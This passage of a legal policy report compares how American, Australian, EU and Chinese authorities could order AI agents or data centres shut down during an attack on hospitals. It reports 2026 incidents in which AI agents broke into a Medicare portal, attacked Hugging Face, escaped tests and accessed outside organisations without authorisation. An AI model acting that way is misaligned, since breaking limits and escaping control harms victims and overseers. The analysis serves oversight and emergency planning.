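If the developer hosts the model, a state or federal shutdown order could stop the agents within minutes, and the required protocol would make compliance more likely. Officials should first limit the tenant's account, where the law lets them. If the tenant runs its own adapted copy, the developer may have nothing to switch off. Officials would then do better to use the governor's general power to order the data centre operator to cut off the tenant's machines. The operator might challenge the order, but it would have little reason to defend a tenant whose software was attacking hospitals.

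None of the proposals is mainly about closing buildings, so closure would also depend on the 1970 Act. The governor could order the site shut or commandeer it. State engineers would then have to deal with the backup generators, which nobody would have rehearsed because the proposed duties to prepare apply to AI companies.

In variant A, where the system runs abroad, a federal order could still stop it if an American company hosted the model. The order would not depend on the disputed theory that using a chatbot is an export. California could try issuing the same order to a company based in the state, but it would face the argument about interstate commerce and probably another about foreign affairs, which the Constitution leaves largely to the federal government.

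In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines, so ordering the developer to shut the model down would not stop them. SB 1047 accounted for this by limiting a full shutdown to copies the developer controlled. A governor could still order hospitals to switch to manual systems, send the National Guard's cyber specialists to help them, and suspend state rules that slowed their recovery.

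## Australia: government directions to operators of critical infrastructure

Part 3A of the Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) lets the government give orders to infrastructure companies during a serious incident. If a company can't or won't deal with a cyber attack, the government can send in its own technicians. These powers are better suited to stopping an AI system inside a data centre than those of American officials, who would have to stretch laws written for wars, sanctions and shortages. Parliament added Part 3A in 2021 with cyber attacks in mind and extended most of it to other incidents in 2024. The Act's definitions don't mention AI, but data storage and processing is one of its eleven critical sectors.

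### Which data centres and AI developers the Act covers

The Act sorts infrastructure into two tiers. A "critical infrastructure asset" has to meet a detailed definition, while a "critical infrastructure sector asset" is anything that relates to one of the eleven sectors. A data centre belongs in the upper tier, as a "critical data storage or processing asset", if:

- its owner or operator sells data storage or processing services
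- the site's whole or main use is to provide those services to government bodies, or to companies responsible for other critical infrastructure
- the services relate to "business critical data", such as personal information about at least 20,000 people or information needed to run critical infrastructure
- the provider knows all this

Infrastructure companies must tell their providers when a service involves such data, which makes it harder for a provider to plead ignorance.

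A data centre that mainly holds government records would qualify for the upper tier. A big cloud site with thousands of ordinary customers might not, because of the words "wholly or primarily". A site that a developer uses mainly to train its own models almost certainly wouldn't, so the upper tier probably excludes some of the sites that matter most for frontier AI.

The Act's definitions could cover some AI developers' systems. The Act counts anything that processes data on computers "on a commercial basis" as a data processing service, and selling access to a hosted model seems to meet that description. Its definition of "asset" includes computer programs and data. If a developer ran a dedicated copy of its model in Canberra to process health records for a government department, that copy could be a critical infrastructure asset. The developer's general chatbot probably couldn't be one,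 since most of its users are neither governments nor infrastructure companies.

Under Part 3A, the minister can authorise emergency orders about assets in either tier, but only if there is an impact on at least one critical infrastructure asset. If AI agents disable a hospital that has an intensive care unit, the hospital is the critical asset. The data centre running the agents only has to belong to the data storage or processing sector, as almost any commercial data centre does. A laboratory that runs an unreleased model purely for its own research is harder to fit into that sector because it isn't selling anything, but the company that rents it the servers would still be covered.

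The minister can also move a particular site into the upper tier by private declaration or by making rules. This would be worth doing before a crisis because it could create duties to register the site and manage its risks.

### Information, action and intervention

The Minister for Home Affairs must personally authorise any Part 3A measure before it can be used. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.

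Directions are also a last resort, available only if no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide "a practical and effective response". This condition should be fairly easy to meet for an AI incident today, because Australia has no AI regulator. It could become harder to meet if the government creates one with overlapping powers, since a company's lawyers might argue that the minister should have left the matter to the regulator.

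The authorisation can cover any of three measures.

| | Information direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes a company give information to the Secretary of Home Affairs | Makes a company do, or stop doing, a specified thing | Sends in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence agency |
| Whose agreement it needs | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister, defence minister and prime minister |
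| Extra conditions | Proportionate and technically feasible | The same, plus reasonably necessary, and the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | The same as an action direction, plus a finding that an action direction would not be effective; cyber security incidents only |
| Consultation | The Secretary consults the company | The company gets 24 hours to comment on a draft | The responsible company, owner or operator gets 24 hours to comment on a draft |
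| Penalty for refusing | Civil penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Civil penalty for failing to assist ASD |

Officials can skip consultation if the delay would frustrate the measure. They can also give authorisations and directions orally when writing them down would take too long, provided they make a written record within 48 hours. In theory, the process could take an hour or two.

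The phrase "unwilling or unable" is useful for AI because an operator that has lost control of a system may be cooperating fully and still be failing. The minister can issue a direction without accusing the operator of anything. The direction can require almost any feasible step, but it can't make a company attack whoever caused the incident. Before choosing a step, the minister must consider its effect on the company's activities, its effect on the functioning of the asset, and the consequences of compliance.

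An intervention request, the most far-reaching of these powers, lets ASD staff analyse the company's computers, install or delete programs, disconnect machines from a network and carry them out of the building. Police may use reasonable force against property, but not against people, to get the staff in. The request covers only computers that belong to the asset it names, so ASD would need another authorisation to follow an AI agent to a different site.

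### Incidents that are not cyber attacks

Until 2024, Part 3A applied only to serious cyber security incidents. The 2024 bill proposed to extend it to all serious incidents, but ASD could still intervene only in cyber incidents, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*. The law now in force follows that proposal.

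The change helps with AI because some AI failures involve no unauthorised access. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent full access to its scheduling system, and the agent wrecks the schedule while following a badly worded instruction. The Act defines a cyber security incident by unauthorised access, modification or impairment, and it's doubtful that the agent did anything unauthorised. Since 2024, the government has been able to give information and action directions even if nothing unauthorised happened.

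The definition of unauthorised access still matters for intervention requests. Access is unauthorised if it is "by a person" who isn't entitled to cause it. The drafters presumably had a human hacker in mind. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems without being told to, the government could argue that the company running the agent caused the access, and would probably succeed. But some doubt would remain about whether officials could use intervention requests, the strongest measure in the Act, in the kind of case where they might need them most. A short amendment could remove that doubt.

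*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on the 2024 reforms, recommended that the definition of a critical data storage or processing asset name AI systems, models and related infrastructure. It also recommended that the bill's explanatory memorandum mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. The definition in force in June 2026 still didn't mention AI.

### Limits, immunity and the courts

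An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can replace it with an identical one as often as seems necessary, and only has to consider how many have already been issued. The minister must revoke an authorisation if the incident no longer requires it. Parliament doesn't vote at any stage, although the Act provides for reports to its intelligence and security committee. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the intelligence agencies, must receive a copy of each authorisation within 48 hours.

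Companies that obey an action direction in good faith are immune from claims for damages, and so are their staff, related companies and contractors. Without this immunity, an operator might hesitate to cut off a tenant, because every customer who lost service could sue. Those customers can't recover their losses from the operator. The Act's compensation provision concerns acquisitions of property, and switching something off may not count as one. A company that receives an information direction can't refuse to answer on the grounds that the answer might incriminate it, but prosecutors generally can't use the answer against it.

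The Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) closed the usual route to court by adding Part 3A decisions to Schedule 1 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, which lists decisions that people can't challenge under that law. The Constitution still guarantees that a company can ask the High Court to rule that the minister exceeded the power, but the case would be difficult to win. As in Britain, the conditions depend on what "satisfied" the minister, so a court would ask only whether the minister's view was reasonable.

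Technology companies, including Microsoft, objected to the intervention power when Parliament considered it in 2021, arguing mainly that outsiders who don't know a company's systems could make an incident worse. This argument has some force for AI, where even the developer may not understand what its system is doing. But the power is available only after the people who know the system have failed.

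People outside government cannot easily tell how often ministers have used Part 3A, because the existence of an authorisation can itself be protected information. The lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that the powers have not been used. The Australian Institute of Company Directors said it understood that the existing ministerial directions powers "have not been utilised to date" (AICD 2026), but it was commenting on proposals to change an older power in Part 3 of the Act, so its statement may not cover Part 3A.

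Section 32, the main power in Part 3, lets the minister order an infrastructure company to act when there is a risk to security. The power is slow to use because the minister must first obtain an adverse security assessment of the company, negotiate in good faith, and normally give 28 days' notice. "Security" has the same meaning as in the law governing ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. That definition centres on threats like espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so it fits a malfunctioning AI agent poorly.

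In 2026 the government consulted on making these directions easier to use. According to the law firm Ashurst, the government thought two preconditions had hindered use of the section 32 power: the ASIO assessment and the rule that no other regulatory system could do the job. ASIC, the corporate regulator, supported the aim, arguing that frontier AI models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted to keep the last-resort principle, with an exception for cyber warfare and imminent threats to critical assets. AICD questioned whether several of the proposed new powers were needed, because the action direction in Part 3A is already broad. AICD seems right about emergencies, but the Part 3 changes would matter more for slow risks, such as a supplier the government distrusts.

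### What a national emergency declaration changes

The National Emergency Declaration Act 2020, which Parliament passed after the 2019–20 bushfires, lets the Governor-General declare a national emergency on the prime minister's advice. The emergency must have caused, or be likely to cause, harm of national significance to people, property, the environment or an essential service. If an AI system disabled hospitals across several states, that would plausibly qualify. A declaration lasts up to three months, and the government can extend it.

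The Australian statute is far more modest than Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. It gives ministers no general power to make emergency law or direct companies. Ministers can relax some paperwork requirements in federal law, and an emergency declaration also makes certain powers in other statutes available or easier to use.

Part 3A is one of those. If an incident relates to a declared emergency, the minister no longer needs to find a material risk of serious prejudice to the country. Every other condition remains, including the last-resort condition and the requirement that the incident affect a critical infrastructure asset. In the test incident, a declaration would make little difference, because failing hospitals and payments easily meet the ordinary test. It might help more at an early stage, when officials expected an AI system to do widespread harm but had little evidence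 of how serious it would be. Even then, much of the difficulty would remain, because the prime minister would have to be satisfied, on the same limited evidence, that nationally significant harm was likely.

### Does Australia need a plan for AI crises?

Legal powers are of limited use if officials don't know who should respond to a crisis. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis management framework, which assigns each type of hazard to a lead minister and department. In *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026), Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this isn't enough because AI incidents don't match any hazard on the list. They think officials would therefore default to the plan for cyber attacks.

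Their best examples involve no attack on a computer. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon, for instance, hasn't compromised any system or data. Treating that as a cyber incident, they argue, would put the wrong people in charge with "the wrong playbook". They want a separate plan that settles in advance who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model or rolling back an AI service, and what else would stop working as a result. They also want officials to meet AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis, since most of those companies have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers.

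China already names AI security in its national emergency plan, which Grundy and Sadler present as the model. For an attack on hospitals, Part 3A gives Australian ministers clearer authority than their British or American counterparts have, so the claim that Australia might have "no clear authority to respond" is the weaker part of Grundy and Sadler's case. But they are right about the biological weapon. Part 3A would apply only if officials expected the weapon to affect a critical infrastructure asset, for example by overwhelming hospitals, and by then stopping the chatbot might achieve nothing. They also ask the government to review the Act so that it clearly covers providers of high-end AI computing, which would settle the doubts about training sites.

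In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) restated its position that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. A few months later, an incident tested the government's arrangements.

### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

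*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The public heard on about 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure.

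Part 3A would have been of little use. The Act excludes assets that the federal government owns unless the minister has declared or prescribed them, so the portal probably wasn't a critical infrastructure asset. The harm was also too small, and the agent had finished almost twelve weeks before the government could have given an order. The government lacked information and had no general duty on AI companies to fall back on.

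The prime minister's department then reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but weren't designed for novel incidents like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. The review also concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, so every agency that leads a response needs to reassess its plans. This supports much of what Grundy and Sadler said in February, although they wanted one dedicated AI plan and the review's summary focuses more on revising existing ones.

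On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what it plans:

- a dedicated AI safety regulator, with "significant penalties" for companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties
- penalties for companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't rapidly report cyber security incidents
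- possible changes to the criminal law, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm

National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, had already discussed new AI laws on 26 August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). That was two weeks before OpenAI's email. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

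The reporting duty directly addresses what went wrong in September. But none of the announced measures appears to let the regulator stop a running model. If that stays true, an emergency stop would still depend on Part 3A, and a penalty imposed months later would not help a hospital that was offline. The proposed offence might help indirectly, because a developer that could be prosecuted for its agent's conduct has a strong reason to keep a working way to shut the agent down.

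### The test incident under Australian law

If the data centre were in Sydney and its AI agents were disrupting hospitals and payments, the minister could reasonably see a serious risk to social and economic stability. Any affected hospital with an intensive care unit is a critical infrastructure asset. The last-resort condition is harder to assess, because a state's own emergency law might also allow officials to close the building. But the test is whether another system offers a practical and effective response, and having police lock the building probably wouldn't be one.

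To find out what is running, the Secretary could direct the data centre operator to answer questions within hours. The Secretary could also question the tenant if it sells services from its servers, because that puts it in the data processing sector, but a tenant that uses the servers only for its own business may not be covered. The developer is covered if it sells access to its models. The Secretary could not make any of these companies intercept the agents' communications, because the Act keeps the ordinary ban on interception in place.

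The Act is strongest on isolation, where it offers a clearer sequence of steps than any American or British law in force. The operator has already tried and failed to stop the agents, so it counts as "unable", and the minister could authorise an order to cut power to the tenant's machines. The operator would be immune from claims by the tenant. If it couldn't carry out the order, ASD could enter the building and disconnect the machines itself, provided the prime minister and defence minister agreed.

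An action direction could also close the whole site, but, as in Britain, the minister would first need to know which hospitals depend on it. It is also unclear whether anyone has practised such a closure. The Act lets the government require cyber security exercises only for assets that the minister has declared "systems of national significance", and an ordinary commercial data centre may not be one.

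In variant A, the system runs abroad. The Act applies outside Australia and to foreign companies. It excludes foreign assets from the upper tier but not from the definition of a sector asset, so the minister could arguably direct an American developer to cut off the account behind the attack. A developer with Australian customers would probably comply. If the operator were hostile or unknown, the minister would have to order Australian telecoms companies to block the traffic.

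Part 3A would not apply in the reverse case, where agents in Sydney were attacking hospitals in New Zealand and no Australian critical infrastructure was affected or likely to be. If New Zealand asked Australia to act, the government would have to rely on the operator's voluntary cooperation or on criminal law.

In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines. Most of these machines are outside the critical sectors, and ASD's right to demand access to premises doesn't extend to homes. The minister could still direct hospitals and payment companies to disconnect vulnerable systems or install a fix, but only if they were unwilling or unable to protect themselves, and the others would presumably be taking these steps already.

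## European Union: powers to restrict AI models and the limits of EU crisis law

Australia's home affairs minister can give orders to a data centre, its tenant and an AI developer under a single law. In the European Union, different authorities hold these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict or recall an AI model in all 27 member states, but it has no comparable power over the data centre where the model runs. National authorities can close a data centre, but only on their own territory.

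### The Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI systems, such as a chatbot, from general-purpose AI models, such as the trained model behind the chatbot. The strictest rules for models apply to the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must assess and reduce those risks. The Act also covers American and Chinese providers if they place a model on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

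The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's powers come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act, which it has published online.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a provider | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
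| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed | The AI Office consults a board of national representatives first |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

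The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93, so in practice these requests are orders. The Commission can require risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing or recalling the model. A literal reading would let the Commission take the harsher step sooner, though a court would still expect evidence that the step was necessary.

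The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from the people who use it or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider that hosts its own model could recall it by switching off access for EU customers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who points out that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and was using another.

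### How fast an order could come

The AI Act sets no minimum deadline for answering an information request, so the Commission could demand a reply within hours. Restricting a model would normally take longer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that model providers have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which normally gives companies at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

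In July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider broke the Act.

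That last condition could be a problem if a provider follows every rule and still loses control of a model, because there would be no infringement to find. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93, which requires necessity but not wrongdoing. Interim measures also have no expiry rule, although the regulation ties them to the period before formal proceedings begin.

The legal basis for the interim measures is also open to challenge. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a technology trade association, argued that the AI Act allows interim measures against AI systems but not against models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act does not grant. The association also wanted a right to be heard and proof of a "direct and immediate" risk. In the final text, the Commission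 extended the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days but kept the interim measures.

CCIA Europe has a fairly strong case on the first point. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a product off the market is hard to describe as either. The list of conduct that can lead to a fine does not mention interim measures, so a provider might also argue that it could ignore such a measure without penalty. The Commission could avoid both arguments by using Article 93 and skipping the hearing on grounds of urgency.

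If the Commission already had good evidence, it could probably restrict a model within one to three days. In a non-urgent case, the hearing alone would take two weeks, and an evaluation could add months. A provider could challenge the order in the EU courts, but it would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

The Commission's approach to enforcement suggests that the slower estimate is more likely. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office treats technical dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

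### Who supervises AI systems

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the Commission and the member states. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including high-risk ones such as those that help run critical infrastructure. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved part of this work to the EU's AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise systems in the first group that are used in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and financial institutions. The AI Office therefore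 supervises a developer that sells an AI agent built on its own model, while a national authority supervises a hospital supplier that builds an agent on another company's model.

The AI Office's powers over AI systems are in some ways stronger than its powers over models. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. Its inspectors can also enter business premises, with help from national police if someone obstructs them, and seal the premises during an inspection. Sealing is the closest the AI Act comes to closing a site, but it does not turn off the computers inside. It also applies only to premises of the company under investigation, which in a colocation data centre would be a tenant rather than the landlord.

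The same regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until these dates, national authorities will often have no duties for high-risk systems to enforce.

### The research exemption and the late-2026 inquiries

The Act excludes AI used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company, as the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* sets out. The exclusion depends on what the AI is for, not on how much damage it does, so the Act still covers a commercial agent that threatens national security. It does not cover a military agent that escapes, even if that agent runs in an ordinary data centre.

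The exclusion for research and testing matters more at present because several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The Act's preamble justifies this by the need to support innovation and scientific freedom, which is reasonable for most laboratory work but less so for tests that could cause such incidents.

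The Commission is now investigating two of them: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the inquiries on 14 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

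The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Providers must also report their most capable models to the Commission while still developing them, a duty that would make little sense if the Act had no force before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the inquiries suggest the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

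The wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers who disagree. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as placing something on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these agents' escapes onto the internet.

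The exemption seems strongest for a model that no customer has used, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release before the attack, at least if customers in the EU already had access. It is also weaker when a company uses an unreleased agent for ordinary work, because putting a system into service for one's own use is arguably more than testing it. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, for example, was researching medical spending.

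Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He describes the Office's power to restrict or recall models as covering those "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether it covers unreleased models. Access to information is also a problem. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

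By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies, and Bloomberg reported that proceedings could begin in December or January. More than four months had passed since 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. Neither case involved stopping an attack in progress, and the Commission would presumably move faster if hospitals were failing. But nothing in either case suggests that it has practised acting within days.

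### Two crisis laws that miss the target

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a crisis response mechanism in Article 36. Legislators added it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. An AI attack on hospitals in several countries would probably qualify. The Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. It can then require very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to limit any contribution.

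Article 36 of the Digital Services Act has better safeguards than the AI Act's interim measures. The actions the Commission requires of a company must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate. They can last at most three months, extendable by up to three more, and the Commission must publish its decision. But the company chooses the specific measures, so the Commission could not order it to switch off a model.

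A model on its own is neither a platform nor a search engine, but a popular chatbot with a search function could be either, and the July 2026 regulation expressly allows for AI systems that qualify. The Commission could then use Article 36 to require the provider to address the chatbot's part in a crisis, for example if the chatbot were giving people instructions for an attack. Article 36 does not cover a data centre, or an agent that one tenant runs for its own purposes.

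The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 2026. Legislators wrote it after member states closed borders and blocked mask exports during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council, which represents national governments, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time if a crisis severely disrupts free movement or essential supply chains. The Commission can then gather information from companies about crisis-relevant supplies and ask them to prioritize certain orders.

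This law is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving, so it contains no power to stop a model or close a data centre. It might help hospitals obtain replacement equipment, but only to a limited extent, because most of its provisions exclude medical devices, semiconductors, energy and financial services. Those exclusions cover much of what a government would want to secure during an AI attack on hospitals and payments.

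### Why closing a site is a national decision

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU has no police force that could enter a building. Emergency decisions can therefore differ sharply from one member state to another. In 2024, for example, France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia under its own law.

EU cyber security law also relies on national authorities. The NIS 2 directive lets them give binding instructions to data centre and cloud companies, but each company generally falls under the authorities of the country where it has its main establishment. If a company based in the Netherlands runs a data centre in Germany, its cyber security supervisor is Dutch. German officials could ask the Dutch for help, but during an attack they would probably look for a law that applies based on the data centre's location.

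Frankfurt, in the German state of Hesse, has the country's largest cluster of data centres. Hesse's public safety law lets the police and other safety authorities take whatever measures are necessary to avert a danger to public safety, in any industry and without a declaration of emergency. They can give orders to the person who caused the danger or to whoever controls a dangerous object. They can call on someone uninvolved, such as a network provider, only if the danger is serious and immediate and those people cannot stop it. The uninvolved person can claim compensation.

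Hesse's authorities must choose the suitable measure that does the least harm, which here would mean disconnecting one tenant before closing the whole site. An objection does not suspend an urgent police order, but a company can ask an administrative court to suspend it within hours or days. In theory, a local police chief could therefore close a data centre faster than the Commission could restrict a chatbot. However, a police force is unlikely to know which racks to disconnect or which hospitals depend on them.

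### The test incident in the EU

Suppose the data centre in the test incident is in Frankfurt, and its AI agents are disrupting hospitals and payments in several member states.

The Commission could ask the model's developer what the agents can do and how to stop them. It could also demand access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure to carry out an evaluation. Article 91 does not let it question the data centre operator or a tenant that merely uses the model, so the list of tenants would have to come from national authorities. NIS 2 requires the operator to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but the warning may go to another country's authority.

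If the developer hosts the model, the Commission could order it to restrict the model across the EU. This would stop the agents, but also other services that depend on the model, unless the developer could comply by closing one account. If the tenant runs its own copy, the Hesse authorities would have to act. They could order the operator to cut off that tenant's machines and, if this failed, to close the site. Hospitals in Spain or Poland would then depend on a decision by German officials, who might weigh the loss of local services more heavily than harm abroad.

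The Commission is more useful in variant A, where the system runs outside the EU. A large developer would not want to lose access to the EU market, so it would probably obey a Commission order even if its computers were in Texas. If the foreign operator has its own copy of the model and no business in Europe, member states could only block its traffic. If the system runs in another member state, such as Ireland, the Irish authorities would have to close the site.

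In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines. The Commission could order the provider to stop offering downloads, but it could not recall the copies. If the model was released before 2 August 2025, the Act's rules for general-purpose models will not apply to it until August 2027 (European Commission, 2025). Germany's federal cyber security agency can order large telecoms companies to redirect harmful traffic or send clean-up commands to infected computers. Legislators designed this power for malicious software that spreads without the owners' knowledge, so it might work against copies that an agent had installed, but not against copies that people had chosen to run.

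## China: emergency planning that names AI

A county government in China can order a data centre to stop work under the same law it uses for floods. It needs no court order, vote or declared state of emergency, and it can give orders to both the site's operator and its tenants. China's national emergency plan also mentions AI, but its text does not fully support the view of some foreign commentators that it is the world's first plan for an AI crisis.

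### Four classes of emergency

The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* dates from 2007, and the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised it in 2024. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm and that requires emergency measures. It mentions AI only as a tool for emergency managers, so an AI incident has to fit one of the law's four general classes of emergency.

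| Class | AI incident that might fit | Who leads nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | None obvious | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Accident, including cyber and data security incidents | Agents that break into hospital systems | Cyberspace Administration |
| Public health | Release of a pathogen made with AI help | National Health Commission |
| Public security, including financial incidents | A payments failure that causes panic | Ministry of Public Security |

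The class of incident determines which powers officials have. After an accident, the revised law lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activity that could worsen the harm. In a public security incident, the government can take control of buildings, equipment, fuel and electricity in a particular area. An attack on hospitals and payment systems could belong to either class, so officials would probably have the powers they wanted.

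Officials grade accidents, natural disasters and public health incidents from "common" to "especially serious". They issue warnings before an event, from blue up to red, and set the government's response at one of four levels. Under the national plan, they are to raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk events outside normal experience. That instruction would suit the escape of an AI system that had done little damage so far.

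The county where an emergency happens acts first and reports to higher authorities. The province normally takes command of serious and especially serious incidents. The State Council, China's cabinet, can set up a national command for the gravest incidents, and that command's orders have the same legal force as the State Council's own.

### AI in the national emergency plan

Grundy and Sadler call China "the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis" in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. They say the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks.

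The plan's text, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) reprinted, mentions AI once, in a paragraph on what officials should monitor. That paragraph's list begins with the weather and ends with "unusual financial movements, network data security, artificial intelligence security and the like". The plan does not include AI in its list of emergency types, name a lead agency for AI incidents, or describe how to stop an AI system.

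Chinese authorities are probably seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. In an April 2025 speech, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from AI's place on the monitoring list, but this is weaker evidence because the list also includes plant pests and traffic conditions.

If an AI agent attacked hospitals tomorrow, officials would therefore most likely use their arrangements for cyber incidents. Grundy and Sadler fear the same would happen in Australia. The health commission would handle an AI-made pathogen.

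The closest thing China has to a published AI crisis plan is a guide for companies. TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, adopted it on 15 September 2025 to help providers of generative AI services handle security incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyber attacks, and ranks their severity partly by the importance of the service and the losses to the business. It covers companies' work from preparation to recovery but does not set out what ministers should do.

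The government seems to consider the work unfinished. A March 2026 planning document called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", including emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). China has gone further than Australia by naming AI in its national plan and writing a guide for companies. It may also have unpublished plans, but the published ones do not amount to a national plan for an AI crisis.

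### Restricting network communications

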